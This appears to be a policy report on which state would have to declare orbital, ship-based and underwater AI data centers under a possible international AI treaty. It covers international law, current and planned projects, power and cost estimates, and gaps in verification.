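# Data Centers in Orbit, at Sea and Under Water: Which State Would Have to Declare Them Under an AI Treaty?

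## What a facility declaration is and why location matters

A facility declaration is a state's formal report, under a treaty, that a facility exists, where it is and what it contains. States have exchanged such reports about warships, missiles and chemical plants, and researchers drafting possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) propose the same for large data centers. On land, the state where the data center stands would usually be the one to declare it. But companies have begun to place servers on the seabed, and others plan to put them on ships, platforms and satellites. *Is AI's Next Frontier Underwater and in Orbit?* (Bazilian, Gilbert and Matisek, 2026) attributes the move to tightening limits on power, cooling, land and permits. A data center in one of these places may fall under the jurisdiction of several states, or of a state that has not signed the treaty, and other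 states may be unable to find it.

### Why an agreement would cover data centers

An AI data center houses specialized chips, often many thousands of them, with fast links between them so that they can work on one task. The largest centers need heavy cooling and electricity on the scale of gigawatts. The two main jobs of an AI data center are training, in which the chips process large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, and inference, in which the finished model answers its users. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), inference benefits from being close to users because delay matters, while training depends far less on location. Proposals for AI agreements mostly aim to limit training, which, as far as delay is concerned, is also the activity a developer could most easily move somewhere remote.

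*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one full draft of such an agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that regards AI far smarter than humans as an extinction risk. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the computation used to train it instead. They can do this by counting AI chips, which are expensive and specialized, because the most advanced models take thousands of them. They concede that this approach weakens as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, and the size of cluster worth watching shrinks at the same pace. A satellite or capsule too small to matter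 in a treaty's first year might therefore matter in its third.

Parties to milder agreements would also need to know about each other's data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules such as a duty to test a model for weapons-related risks before wide release. A state could evade that rule by running the model on computers that nobody else knew about. Whether states could verify such rules is still open, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, expects verification to be possible within a few years for AI that runs in data centers, given serious effort.

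### What a declaration would contain

Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported. Under the MIRI draft, each party would give the agreement's technical body a register within 120 days of entry into force. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the AI chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (a unit explained below), and how the chips connect to one another. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

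The location entry is meant for a site that stays in one place between updates. A ship can cross an ocean well within 90 days, and a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. A useful entry for either would have to identify it (by a hull number or a set of orbital elements) and probably give a way to track it.

Scher and colleagues cite older treaties as precedents. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams. States have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. These agreements also forbid certain activities outside declared sites, and an inspector who finds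 an unlisted facility has found a violation regardless of what the facility was doing.

A list of coordinates can also serve as a list of targets. The START I exchange was classified, and states would have similar reasons to keep data center locations secret. According to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026.

No AI treaty with facility declarations is in force, though states have reached other agreements on AI. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported one in July 2026. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These measures fall short of an inventory of chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their draft did not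 exist.

### From chips to power

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Knowing how much power each unit needs helps in judging how many a satellite or capsule could hold. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone, and about 150 MW with the surrounding processors, network cards, power supplies and switches. The larger figure works out to 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent, so the 16 units of the MIRI threshold need about 24 kW.

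The figure is rough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assumes about 1 kW, and newer chips do more computing per watt than the H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.5 kW each | Power at 1 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | 16 kW |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1 MW |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 10 MW |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 100 MW |

On land, a small cluster is hard to tell apart from other users of electricity. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a steady load of 100 kW, about four times what the threshold implies, looks like that of any mid-size business with refrigeration or telecom equipment. Even a load of 10 MW is not enough on its own to identify a facility as an AI site. At sea and in orbit, there are fewer other users to confuse a cluster with, and its power has to come from a visible or traceable source, such as solar panels, a ship's generators or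 a cable to shore.

### Territory, jurisdiction, control and responsibility

Discussions of who "has" a data center tend to treat four legal relations as one. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, separated three of them when it drafted rules on dangerous activities with effects across borders. Those rules concern physical harm, which an undeclared data center need not cause, but they explain when an activity is under a state's "jurisdiction or control", a phrase that recurs in treaties.

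Territory is the simplest of these links. According to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state has jurisdiction over activities on its territory, and a territorial claim prevails over competing claims by other states. The Commission allows exceptions. For example, if a foreign ship causes harm while exercising its right of innocent passage through coastal waters, the ship's flag state has to comply with the rules instead of the coastal state.

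Jurisdiction covers any activity over which international law authorizes a state to exercise its authority, on its territory or elsewhere. The Commission names outer space and the high seas as places where there may be no territorial link. It gives a flag state's authority over its ships as the most common example of jurisdiction without such a link. When more than one state has jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply, jointly where appropriate.

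Control is the least clear of the four terms because it has at least three meanings. The Commission uses it to cover cases where a state exercises power without the legal right to do so, as South Africa did in Namibia. In the law of state responsibility, it can mean a state's hold over particular people. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a private person's conduct counts as the state's own if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Writers on data centers often use the word to mean the ability to cut off the machines or compel access to them. A treaty that used the word without defining it would let parties choose the meaning that spared them a declaration.

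The other relations make a state internationally responsible only when it already has a duty. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation binding on it at the time. Conduct includes omissions. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. Responsibility does not always require damage. The Commission gives the example of a treaty duty to enact a law, which a state breaches simply by failing to enact the law. A duty to declare would presumably work the same way.

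So a company that hides servers does not thereby put its government in breach. The government's own failure to find out and report may do so, provided that a treaty placed that duty on it. The general law of responsibility cannot supply the duty, because it takes the content of obligations from elsewhere. (Space law has a stricter rule for private activities, in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.)

### Two data centers on land

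The first case is a data center that a US company runs in the United States. The United States has jurisdiction both because the site is on its territory and because the operator is its national, and it can send officials into the site. If it were party to a treaty that required declarations and left the site out, it would be responsible for the omission. A good part of the world's computing capacity fits this pattern. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 54% of it is in the United States.

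If the company's data center were instead in Bahrain, where Amazon has one, the territory would be Bahrain's, and Bahrain would have jurisdiction under the territorial principle. The United States could also claim jurisdiction under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Practical control would be divided. The company would run the machines and have to take US government orders into account, while Bahrain could enter the building and might have the legal power to make the company disclose data or change its operations. Richardson and colleagues stress that a state can claim jurisdiction without getting results, which depend on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

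Which state would have to declare the Bahrain site depends on who joins the treaty and how it defines the duty to declare. If Bahrain and the United States both joined and the duty followed jurisdiction, both might have to list the site, or each might leave it to the other. If only the United States joined, it would have to declare the site only if "jurisdiction" covered American companies abroad. If the duty were instead limited to a party's own territory, no state would have to declare it.

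Companies often operate data centers outside their home country. Among 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operate 18% by number and 48% by investment value. The second figure only approximates their share of computing capacity, because it is based on investment and on public reports up to 2024. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, so outsiders would not know which state to ask about those sites under the nationality principle.

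### The sea and low Earth orbit

A coastal state's authority at sea decreases with distance from the coast. The state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coastal baseline. The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies beyond that, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the baseline. There the state has specific rights, such as those over fishing and energy production, but not sovereignty. The waters beyond every state's EEZ are the high seas, which belong to no state. In all these waters, a ship also has a legal tie to its flag state, the state whose nationality it has, so a vessel near a coast can be subject to two states for different purposes. Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface, has no such zones. A satellite there passes over many countries in a day without being on any country's territory, and its main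 legal tie is to its state of registry, the state that lists it on its register of space objects. Territory settles most cases on land, but a facility beyond the territorial sea or in orbit is not on any state's territory, so a duty to declare it has to rest on a flag, a register, a company's nationality or a new treaty rule.

### Three kinds of declaration gap

A declaration gap occurs when a facility that a treaty's drafters meant to cover goes undeclared. This can happen in three ways, and this report checks in later sections whether each one applies to data centers in orbit and at sea.

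Sometimes no party to a treaty has a duty to declare a particular data center. If the treaty requires each state to declare the facilities on its territory, for example, no state would have to declare servers on a ship on the high seas. Every party could comply fully while the ship stayed off every register, so the natural remedy is better wording.

In other cases the law identifies a state, but that state has not joined the treaty, or has joined but does not declare the facility. Only a party commits a wrongful act by failing to declare, and under the Commission's articles it cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse. Scher and colleagues list both countries that never join and covert projects backed by member governments among the ways their agreement might fail.

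The remaining possibility is that a party has a duty to declare a facility but nobody can check whether it has done so. Baker and colleagues treat showing that no hidden data centers exist as a separate task from checking what goes on inside declared ones. On land, the prospects depend on size. Scher and colleagues think sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. Below that, they rely on domestic authorities, who can demand reports, read sales records and interview technicians. That helps little if the authorities are themselves helping to conceal the site, and it may help less when the servers are hundreds of miles offshore. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers.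 This approach is attractive for facilities at sea or in orbit because their chips have to pass through a port or a launch site, but it works only for chips that somebody was already tracking before they left.

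## Data centers in orbit: what has flown, been licensed and been proposed

The first satellites built mainly for computing carried only a few AI chips. In November 2026 the US government licensed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to operate up to a million much larger satellites, and several other companies have proposed others. A state has nothing to declare until somebody launches these satellites.

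### Satellites that have flown

China launched 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, reports in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that all 12 are operational and have run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. Their reported combined capacity is about 5 quadrillion operations per second. An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion of the simplest AI operations per second, so together the satellites amount to perhaps two or three H100-equivalents.

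Starcloud, a US startup, launched a satellite with a single H100 GPU in November 2025 and used it to run and train small language models. Investors have since put much more money into the company. Jewett (2026) reported the latest round in August in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*.

Both projects' first hardware was far below the 16 H100-equivalents at which the MIRI draft would require a declaration. But the projects showed that AI chips can work in orbit, and that companies or institutes in at least two countries can already put them there.

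### SpaceX's license for Starmind

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that assigns radio frequencies, for authorization of Starmind, its planned constellation of data centers in space. The FCC approved part of the application on November 25 and called this the first US authorization for such a constellation. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the approval did not mean any Starmind satellite was operating.

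The license covers up to one million satellites in six bands between 500 and 1,002 km above the Earth. SpaceX had asked for a range up to 2,000 km. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the deadlines:

| Deadline | Satellites required |
|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 |

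A satellite counts toward a deadline only once it is operating in its assigned orbit. SpaceX also needs further permission for most of the constellation. The FCC accepted the company's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). The other four bands start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX has to file a final debris plan before it uses them. It wants to leave some dead satellites in higher orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere, and the FCC put off deciding whether to allow this. SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all of the satellites above 600 km (Canales, *Starmind*, 2026).

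The FCC said it had no jurisdiction over effects on the environment or astronomy, according to Smith, and it declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense, according to Canales. It denied petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society.

The reported conditions deal mainly with radio interference, debris and deadlines. SpaceX has to report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach. A government could use these reports to check the number of satellites in a treaty declaration, but the reports would not include the number of chips on each satellite. According to the FCC's February 2026 notice on the application, SpaceX plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits, so multiplying the number of satellites by one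 standard capacity could give the wrong total.

### Other plans

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with a plan to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Its design study describes 81 satellites flying in close formation, each carrying Google's own AI chips. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has asked the FCC for permission to operate 51,600 satellites. Smith cites the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, which lists nine companies with orbital data center plans. Five of the nine are American and need FCC approval for their radio links. As of November 25, only SpaceX had approval, and the FCC was still reviewing other applications.

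| Project | Status | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Body (China) | Launched May 2025 | 12 satellites |
| Starcloud's first satellite (US) | Launched November 2025 | 1 satellite with one H100 |
| Starmind (SpaceX, US) | Licensed November 2026 | Up to 1,000,000 satellites |
| Blue Origin's constellation (US) | Applied for | 51,600 satellites |
| Suncatcher (Google, US) | Prototypes planned | 81 satellites in the design study |

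The numbers in applications are upper limits, and companies have reasons to ask for more than they expect to use. Canales, who used to work for Viasat, one of the objectors, expects a pilot fleet at most from Starmind. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist quoted in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), called the full plan "a fantasy". SpaceX has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may not become commercially viable (Via Satellite, 2026, citing Reuters).

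### How an orbital data center works

The satellite runs on solar power. Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the solar panels in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, assumes that panels produce about 400 watts per square meter, so a satellite with 100 kW of power needs about 250 square meters of them, roughly the area of a tennis court.

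Almost all of that power turns into heat in the chips. There is no air or water in space to carry the heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it. The power that a surface can radiate is

P = A × σ × T⁴

where A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power). At 370 K, or about 97°C, each square meter gives off about 1,060 watts. A 100 kW satellite would then need about 94 square meters of radiating surface, or a 47-square-meter panel that radiates from both sides. Because the temperature is raised to the fourth power, a cooler radiator has to be much larger. At 300 K it would need more than twice the area.

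This calculation leaves out the heat that a radiator absorbs and the difficulty of moving heat to it from the chips. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes more of these losses and the aging of the panels. Turyshev calculates that 100 kW requires 564 square meters of panels and 250 square meters of radiator, each more than twice van Berkel's figure. Becker and other critics regard cooling as one of the main obstacles. Forethought considers it manageable, at 2–5% of total cost, but acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators of the required performance at this scale.

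Data centers in orbit can use chips similar to those used on the ground. Chips hardened against radiation are several generations behind, so companies plan to shield ordinary ones and correct the errors that radiation causes. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam and judged that it could tolerate the dose expected over five years. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

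Starmind satellites would exchange data by laser with one another and with Starlink, SpaceX's existing network of more than 10,000 internet satellites. Radio would serve only as a backup for tracking and controlling the Starmind satellites.

### How many satellites a treaty would have to count

Analysts often assume that one satellite has 100 kW of power. SpaceX's next generation of Starlink satellites would generate about that much, according to van Berkel, and a million of them would have 100 gigawatts (GW). At roughly 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, a 100 kW satellite could run about 67 H100-equivalents, four times the MIRI threshold. The number is probably higher for new chips. Van Berkel says a modern 120 kW rack performs half a quintillion operations per second, which would put a 100 kW satellite at about 200 H100-equivalents or more. Each full-size satellite would therefore be large enough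 to need declaring by itself, unlike any in the first generation.

Larger clusters would take many satellites. Turyshev estimates that an orbital data center would weigh about 40 kg for each kilowatt delivered to its computers, or 4 tonnes for a 100 kW satellite. Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is developing, is meant to carry about 150 tonnes when fully reusable. These figures give the following rough totals:

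| H100-equivalents | Power | 100 kW satellites | Mass | Starship launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 15 | 60 tonnes | 1, partly filled |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 150 | 600 tonnes | 4 |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 1,500 | 6,000 tonnes | 40 |

SpaceX has told investors that it wants to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, and that this would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that US regulators have approved or cleared, and notes that Starship has reached orbit only twice. If full, 145 launches could carry more than 500 MW of computing, or over 350,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX would need many of those launches for other purposes, and may not reach that rate for years. Even so, a constellation much smaller than the company plans could matter a great deal to a treaty.

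Keeping a register of such a constellation would also be a lot of work. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so maintaining a million of them would mean 200,000 new satellites a year, or around 50,000 changes in each 90-day update under the MIRI draft. Some chips would also fail before their satellites were replaced. Forethought assumes that a constellation loses 9% of its computing capacity each year because nobody can go up and replace broken parts.

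### What computing in orbit would cost

Forethought's model compares the cost of 1 GW of computing over five years in three orbital and three ground scenarios. The computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every scenario, so the differences come from power, cooling, buildings, maintenance and launch. A ground data center costs $37.6 billion if it uses the grid, and between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion if it generates its own power. The cost in orbit depends mostly on the price of a launch, which Forethought puts at roughly $1,500 per kilogram today.

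| Launch price per kg | Starship reuse needed | Effect on power costs | Cost of 1 GW in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | Booster only, about 10 flights | Space solar matches off-grid solar on Earth | $48.2 billion |
| $100 | Both stages, about 10 flights | Space solar is cheaper than off-grid solar | $35.0 billion |
| $50 | Both stages, about 25 flights | Space solar beats every current source on Earth | $30.3 billion |

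The last two orbital scenarios also assume lighter servers. At $100 per kilogram, a whole data center in orbit would cost about the same as one on the ground, and only 7% less than one on the grid. Forethought thinks orbital data centers could become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. It does not expect them to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, assuming AI does not transform the economy first. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 GW in 2031, by which time data centers on the ground have grown by perhaps 100 GW.

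Turyshev's analysis is less favorable. For an orbital data center to compete with one on the ground, building and launching the spacecraft could together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before counting communications and operations. Forethought's lower figure of $100 covers launch alone. The public price of a launch on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket, about $3,400 per kilogram, is more than three times the top of Turyshev's range.

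Van Berkel estimates a lower launch cost of $2 billion for 1 GW, using an expected Starship price of $200 per kilogram. That figure relies on Musk's claim that a satellite can produce 100 kW per tonne. With Turyshev's estimate of 40 kg per kilowatt, the cost would be $8 billion. The disagreement is partly about how light the satellites can be, and nobody has yet built one of this size to settle it. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, and orbit was the more expensive option in all of them, by a factor of roughly 1.5 in the most favorable and over 3 in the least.

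These comparisons matter less for a developer that wants to avoid a treaty, because it needs orbit only to be affordable, not cheaper. In Forethought's most expensive orbital scenario, computing costs 28% more than on the grid. Even at today's prices, launching the 60 tonnes needed for 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $90 million by Forethought's figure, or about $200 million at the public Falcon 9 price. A government or a large company could pay that. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, launch alone would cost $9 billion or more, so cost would be a much greater obstacle to evasion at that scale.

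### Why orbit suits inference better than training

Training a large model is split across many thousands of chips. Each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results before they can continue. Exchanging these results takes time even on the ground, with dense cabling. Van Berkel cites calculations by IMEC, a chip research institute, in which communication accounts for 20–50% of the time needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, depending on the generation of chip. With slower links, chips spend more of their time waiting.

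Satellites have fewer and slower links than racks in a data center. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a data center with 8,000 satellites by their bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can pass per second from one half of the machine to the other. On the ground, layers of switches connect every rack to every other. N racks, each with W links of speed B, have a bisection bandwidth of ½ × N × W × B. Satellites connect directly only to their neighbors. A flat grid of N satellites has a bisection bandwidth of about √N × B, and a cube-shaped formation has N^(2/3) × B.

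For 8,000 nodes, the ground network can carry 4,000 × W links' worth of data at once, compared with 89 for the flat grid and 400 for the cube. Even with one link per rack, the ground network would carry 45 times as much data as the flat grid, and in practice racks have many links. Van Berkel calls the model crude, and bisection bandwidth does overstate the problem when satellites mostly exchange data with their neighbors. The conclusion is that running models in orbit may be feasible, but training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground.

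The bandwidth of a laser link falls with the square of the distance between satellites, so Google's design places 81 of them within a circle with a radius of 1 km. Google hopes for links of up to 10 terabits per second, 100 times faster than Starlink's. If each satellite had 100 kW of power, the group could run about 5,400 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each. Such a cluster could train a fairly capable model, though not one at the frontier.

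Inference needs much less communication. If a model fits on one satellite's chips, that satellite can answer a user's question without help from the others, and text answers take little data to send to the ground. Turyshev finds that general computing for users on Earth works only when a task exchanges little data with the ground relative to the computing it needs, and expects satellites to start by processing data that other spacecraft collect. Forethought expects orbital data centers to be limited to inference, at least early on.

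A treaty that limited only large training runs might therefore have little need to cover orbit at first, but there are still reasons to count the satellites. A company that moved its inference to orbit could use its chips on the ground for training instead. The gap between inference and training is also narrowing. Some current training methods have a model produce many answers and then learn from the best ones, and most of the work in those methods is inference, which satellites could do separately. Engineers are also developing ways to train with less frequent communication.

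Which satellites a treaty covers also depends on its purpose. Under the MIRI draft, chips count regardless of their use, so a satellite above the threshold would be covered even if it only answered users' questions. An agreement that required safety tests before a model's release would have to cover inference in orbit as well.

### Power shortages or regulation?

Operators give mostly practical reasons for going to orbit. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX told the FCC that orbital computing could relieve shortages of power, land and cooling on the ground. Forethought describes waits of several years for grid connections and gas turbines, and some AI companies have already installed their own generators to avoid the delay. These shortages are well documented and would explain the interest in orbit even if no operator wished to avoid AI rules.

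Permits are less clear-cut because they are a form of regulation. Forethought lists avoiding comparable permitting delays as an advantage of orbit, and Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, writes that the plan would sidestep "regulatory limitations" as well as physical ones. The Starmind decision supports this to some extent, because the FCC approved a million satellites without an environmental review. But these rules are about land, construction and pollution, so an operator may want to avoid a local planning board without objecting to a national register of AI chips.

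There is little evidence so far that operators want to escape rules on AI itself. Forethought warns that developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction in space, but does not name a company that plans to do so. SpaceX applied publicly to a US regulator, accepted reporting duties and remains a US company that launches mainly from US soil, which is some evidence against such a plan. But it owns xAI, which develops frontier models, so it would have a direct interest in how a treaty treated satellites.

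No international limit on AI computing exists today, so no company has had a reason to put data centers in orbit to avoid one. A treaty that strictly limited only data centers on land would create that reason, and by then the rockets and satellites might already be available. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to make large-scale orbital computing affordable in the near term, with competitors several years behind. Until they catch up, most large orbital data centers would probably depend on one American company for launch, whatever country their owners came from.

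## Data centers on ships, on platforms and under water

Sea-based data centers are further along than orbital ones. Companies have run at least three of them commercially, the largest with 10–12 MW of power, and shipbuilders are designing floating centers several times that size. Nearly all of these stay close to a coast because their power, data links and repair crews come from land. A few companies want to run data centers without support from land. These could work on the high seas, but the one about to launch will produce only about 30 kW.

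### Barges and ships in port

The simplest design is a barge or ship with server rooms on it, tied up at a quay. It can get electricity and a fiber-optic connection from land, and staff can walk aboard to replace broken parts. It cools the servers with water from the harbor or river, which it returns slightly warmer.

The best-known example is in Stockton, an inland port in California. Many regard it as the first floating data center to go into operation, according to MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* (2026). It sits on a barge hull from the 1970s, and its 10–12 MW could power about 7,000 to 8,000 H100-equivalents if it held only AI servers. Elliott Bay Design Group, a naval architecture firm that helped design it, said in January 2026 that the data center had run successfully for several years.

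Larger barges are harder to power. Elliott Bay told MarineLink that most customers now ask for 50–80 MW and those who want to run AI ask for 100–300 MW, far more than most ships use. If a barge has to make its own electricity, the generators, fuel and backup equipment can take up more space than the data center.

Several companies are working on designs of this kind:

- Seatrium, a Singapore shipbuilder, has a design for a 30 MW barge with six 5 MW modules and its own generators. The barge has no engine and would stay moored to a jetty. According to the trade magazine Offshore, the classification society Bureau Veritas, a private body that certifies ships, has approved the design in principle.
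- Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has nearly finished the basic design of a floating data center that could have two 50 MW units, as Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026) reports from Bloomberg.
- The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines wants to build or convert a ship that would be moored in port and take power from shore or from a second vessel (TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes the plan).
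- Its rival NYK leads a consortium with a similar concept for existing quays.
- Atomarine, a startup, plans barges of 75–100 MW in coastal waters. A gas-fired power vessel would lie alongside, and later perhaps a nuclear one.

At 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, Seatrium's barge could run about 20,000 of them and Samsung's two units about 67,000. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* shows a plan for six barges moored together with a total of 450 MW, enough for roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Barges are the sea-based design best suited to training large models because their chips can sit close together and be connected with ordinary cables.

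A barge can also move, which designers advertise as a way to follow demand, but towing it to another country would change which state had to declare its chips. Ship inspectors might not notice what was on board. In the United States, the Coast Guard does not inspect a floating data center that is tethered to shore and carries no passengers. Most owners still choose to have a classification society certify theirs, according to MarineLink, and those societies do inspect.

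### Capsules on the seabed

An underwater data center is a sealed steel capsule that a crane barge lowers to the seabed. One bundle of cables brings power from shore and carries data both ways. There are two main ways to cool the servers. Some capsules contain dry nitrogen at normal air pressure and use fans and seawater pipes to remove the heat. Others contain a fluid that does not conduct electricity. The fluid absorbs heat directly from the chips and passes it through the walls to the sea. Because it barely compresses, it also helps the capsule withstand the water pressure.

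Microsoft tested the first kind in Project Natick. Teague and colleagues list two trials:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Off San Luis Obispo, California | Off Orkney, Scotland |
| Dates | August to December 2015 | June 2018 to July 2020 |
| Depth | About 11 m | About 36 m |
| Servers | About 24 | 864 |
| Power | Small | 240 kW |

Less than 1% of the servers in the second trial failed, about one-eighth the rate in comparable data centers on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and the absence of people who might knock a cable loose. In the first trial, cooling used only 3% of the power.

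Despite these results, Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Observers often suggest that the capsules were too hard to service and upgrade. Nobody can repair a broken server until a ship raises the whole capsule, so the operator has to move that server's work to others. Capsules are meant to stay under water for three to five years, while a new generation of AI chips comes out every 12 to 18 months.

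Natick also shows that the number of servers is a poor measure of AI capacity. The second capsule had no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues put its computing power at hundreds of trillions of operations per second, which a single H100 can exceed. The capsule would have been far below the MIRI threshold, even though its power supply could have run about 160 H100-equivalents.

The Chinese company Highlander is the only one that runs underwater data centers commercially. It began tests off Hainan in 2021 and added commercial capsules in 2023 and February 2025. The two commercial capsules lie at a depth of about 35 m and hold around 400 servers each. Highlander wants 100 capsules that together perform 2 quintillion operations per second. Each capsule would then average about 10 to 20 H100-equivalents, depending on the precision of the calculations. That is close to the MIRI threshold, so whether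 the capsules had to be declared would depend on which operations the treaty counted and whether it treated connected capsules as one cluster.

Highlander has not disclosed which processors it uses at Hainan. Outsiders know where the capsules are and roughly how many servers are in them, but would need a declaration to learn how many AI chips those servers contain.

Other underwater projects have made less progress. Subsea Cloud, a US company, announced a fluid-filled pod for about 800 servers at a depth of 9 m near Port Angeles, Washington, and a trial off Norway. Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that the company is operating any pod. NetworkOcean, a startup that says it has reserved 2,048 H100s, planned to test a 0.5 MW capsule just below the surface of San Francisco Bay, but two California agencies pointed out that it lacked permits. DeepGreen Holdings, a Massachusetts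 company, has applied for federal permits to study tidal-powered data centers off Eastport, Maine, and in Cook Inlet, Alaska.

These permit disputes and applications would help a government compile its declaration. Anyone who wants to lay a cable or anchor a capsule near a coast normally has to tell the coastal state the location, so an honest government would have a record of the site before any server went into the water.

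### Platforms powered by wind and waves

Highlander's second site, off the Lingang district of Shanghai, gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm through a submarine cable and the rest from the grid. Unlike the Hainan capsules, the structure stands partly above the water. It began operating in May 2026 with 192 racks and 2.3 MW, and Highlander plans to expand it to 24 MW. With only AI servers, the present site could run about 1,500 H100-equivalents and the expanded site about 16,000. Highlander has not said what processors it uses here either.

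Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, wants to do without the cable. Each unit of its planned Blue Core data center would combine a wave-powered generator with solar panels and batteries, and supply 500 kW to 1 MW to servers on board. A closed loop would pass the servers' heat to the sea. Mocean says cooling would take about 5% of the energy, compared with up to 35% at some data centers on land. The units would use the mooring system of its existing wave generators and exchange data with shore by satellite. A crew could remove one unit for repairs or new chips while the others kept running.

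Mocean has demonstrated only a small part of this. Its earlier wave generator survived a 13-month sea trial with waves up to 40 feet (12 m) high, but it produced about 10 kW, and less in calmer seas, according to TechSpot. A Blue Core unit would need at least 50 times as much from its combined sources. Mocean's chief executive wants to deploy 1 GW within five years, which would take 1,000 to 2,000 units. But according to Offshore, the company expects early commercial deployments only from 2030.

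Two US companies are at an even earlier stage. Ocean Power Technologies, which makes power-generating buoys, and Stratum Holdings have signed a non-binding letter of intent to study offshore data centers (Offshore Engineer's *OPT, Stratum Join Forces on Renewable-Powered Offshore Data Centers* (2026)).

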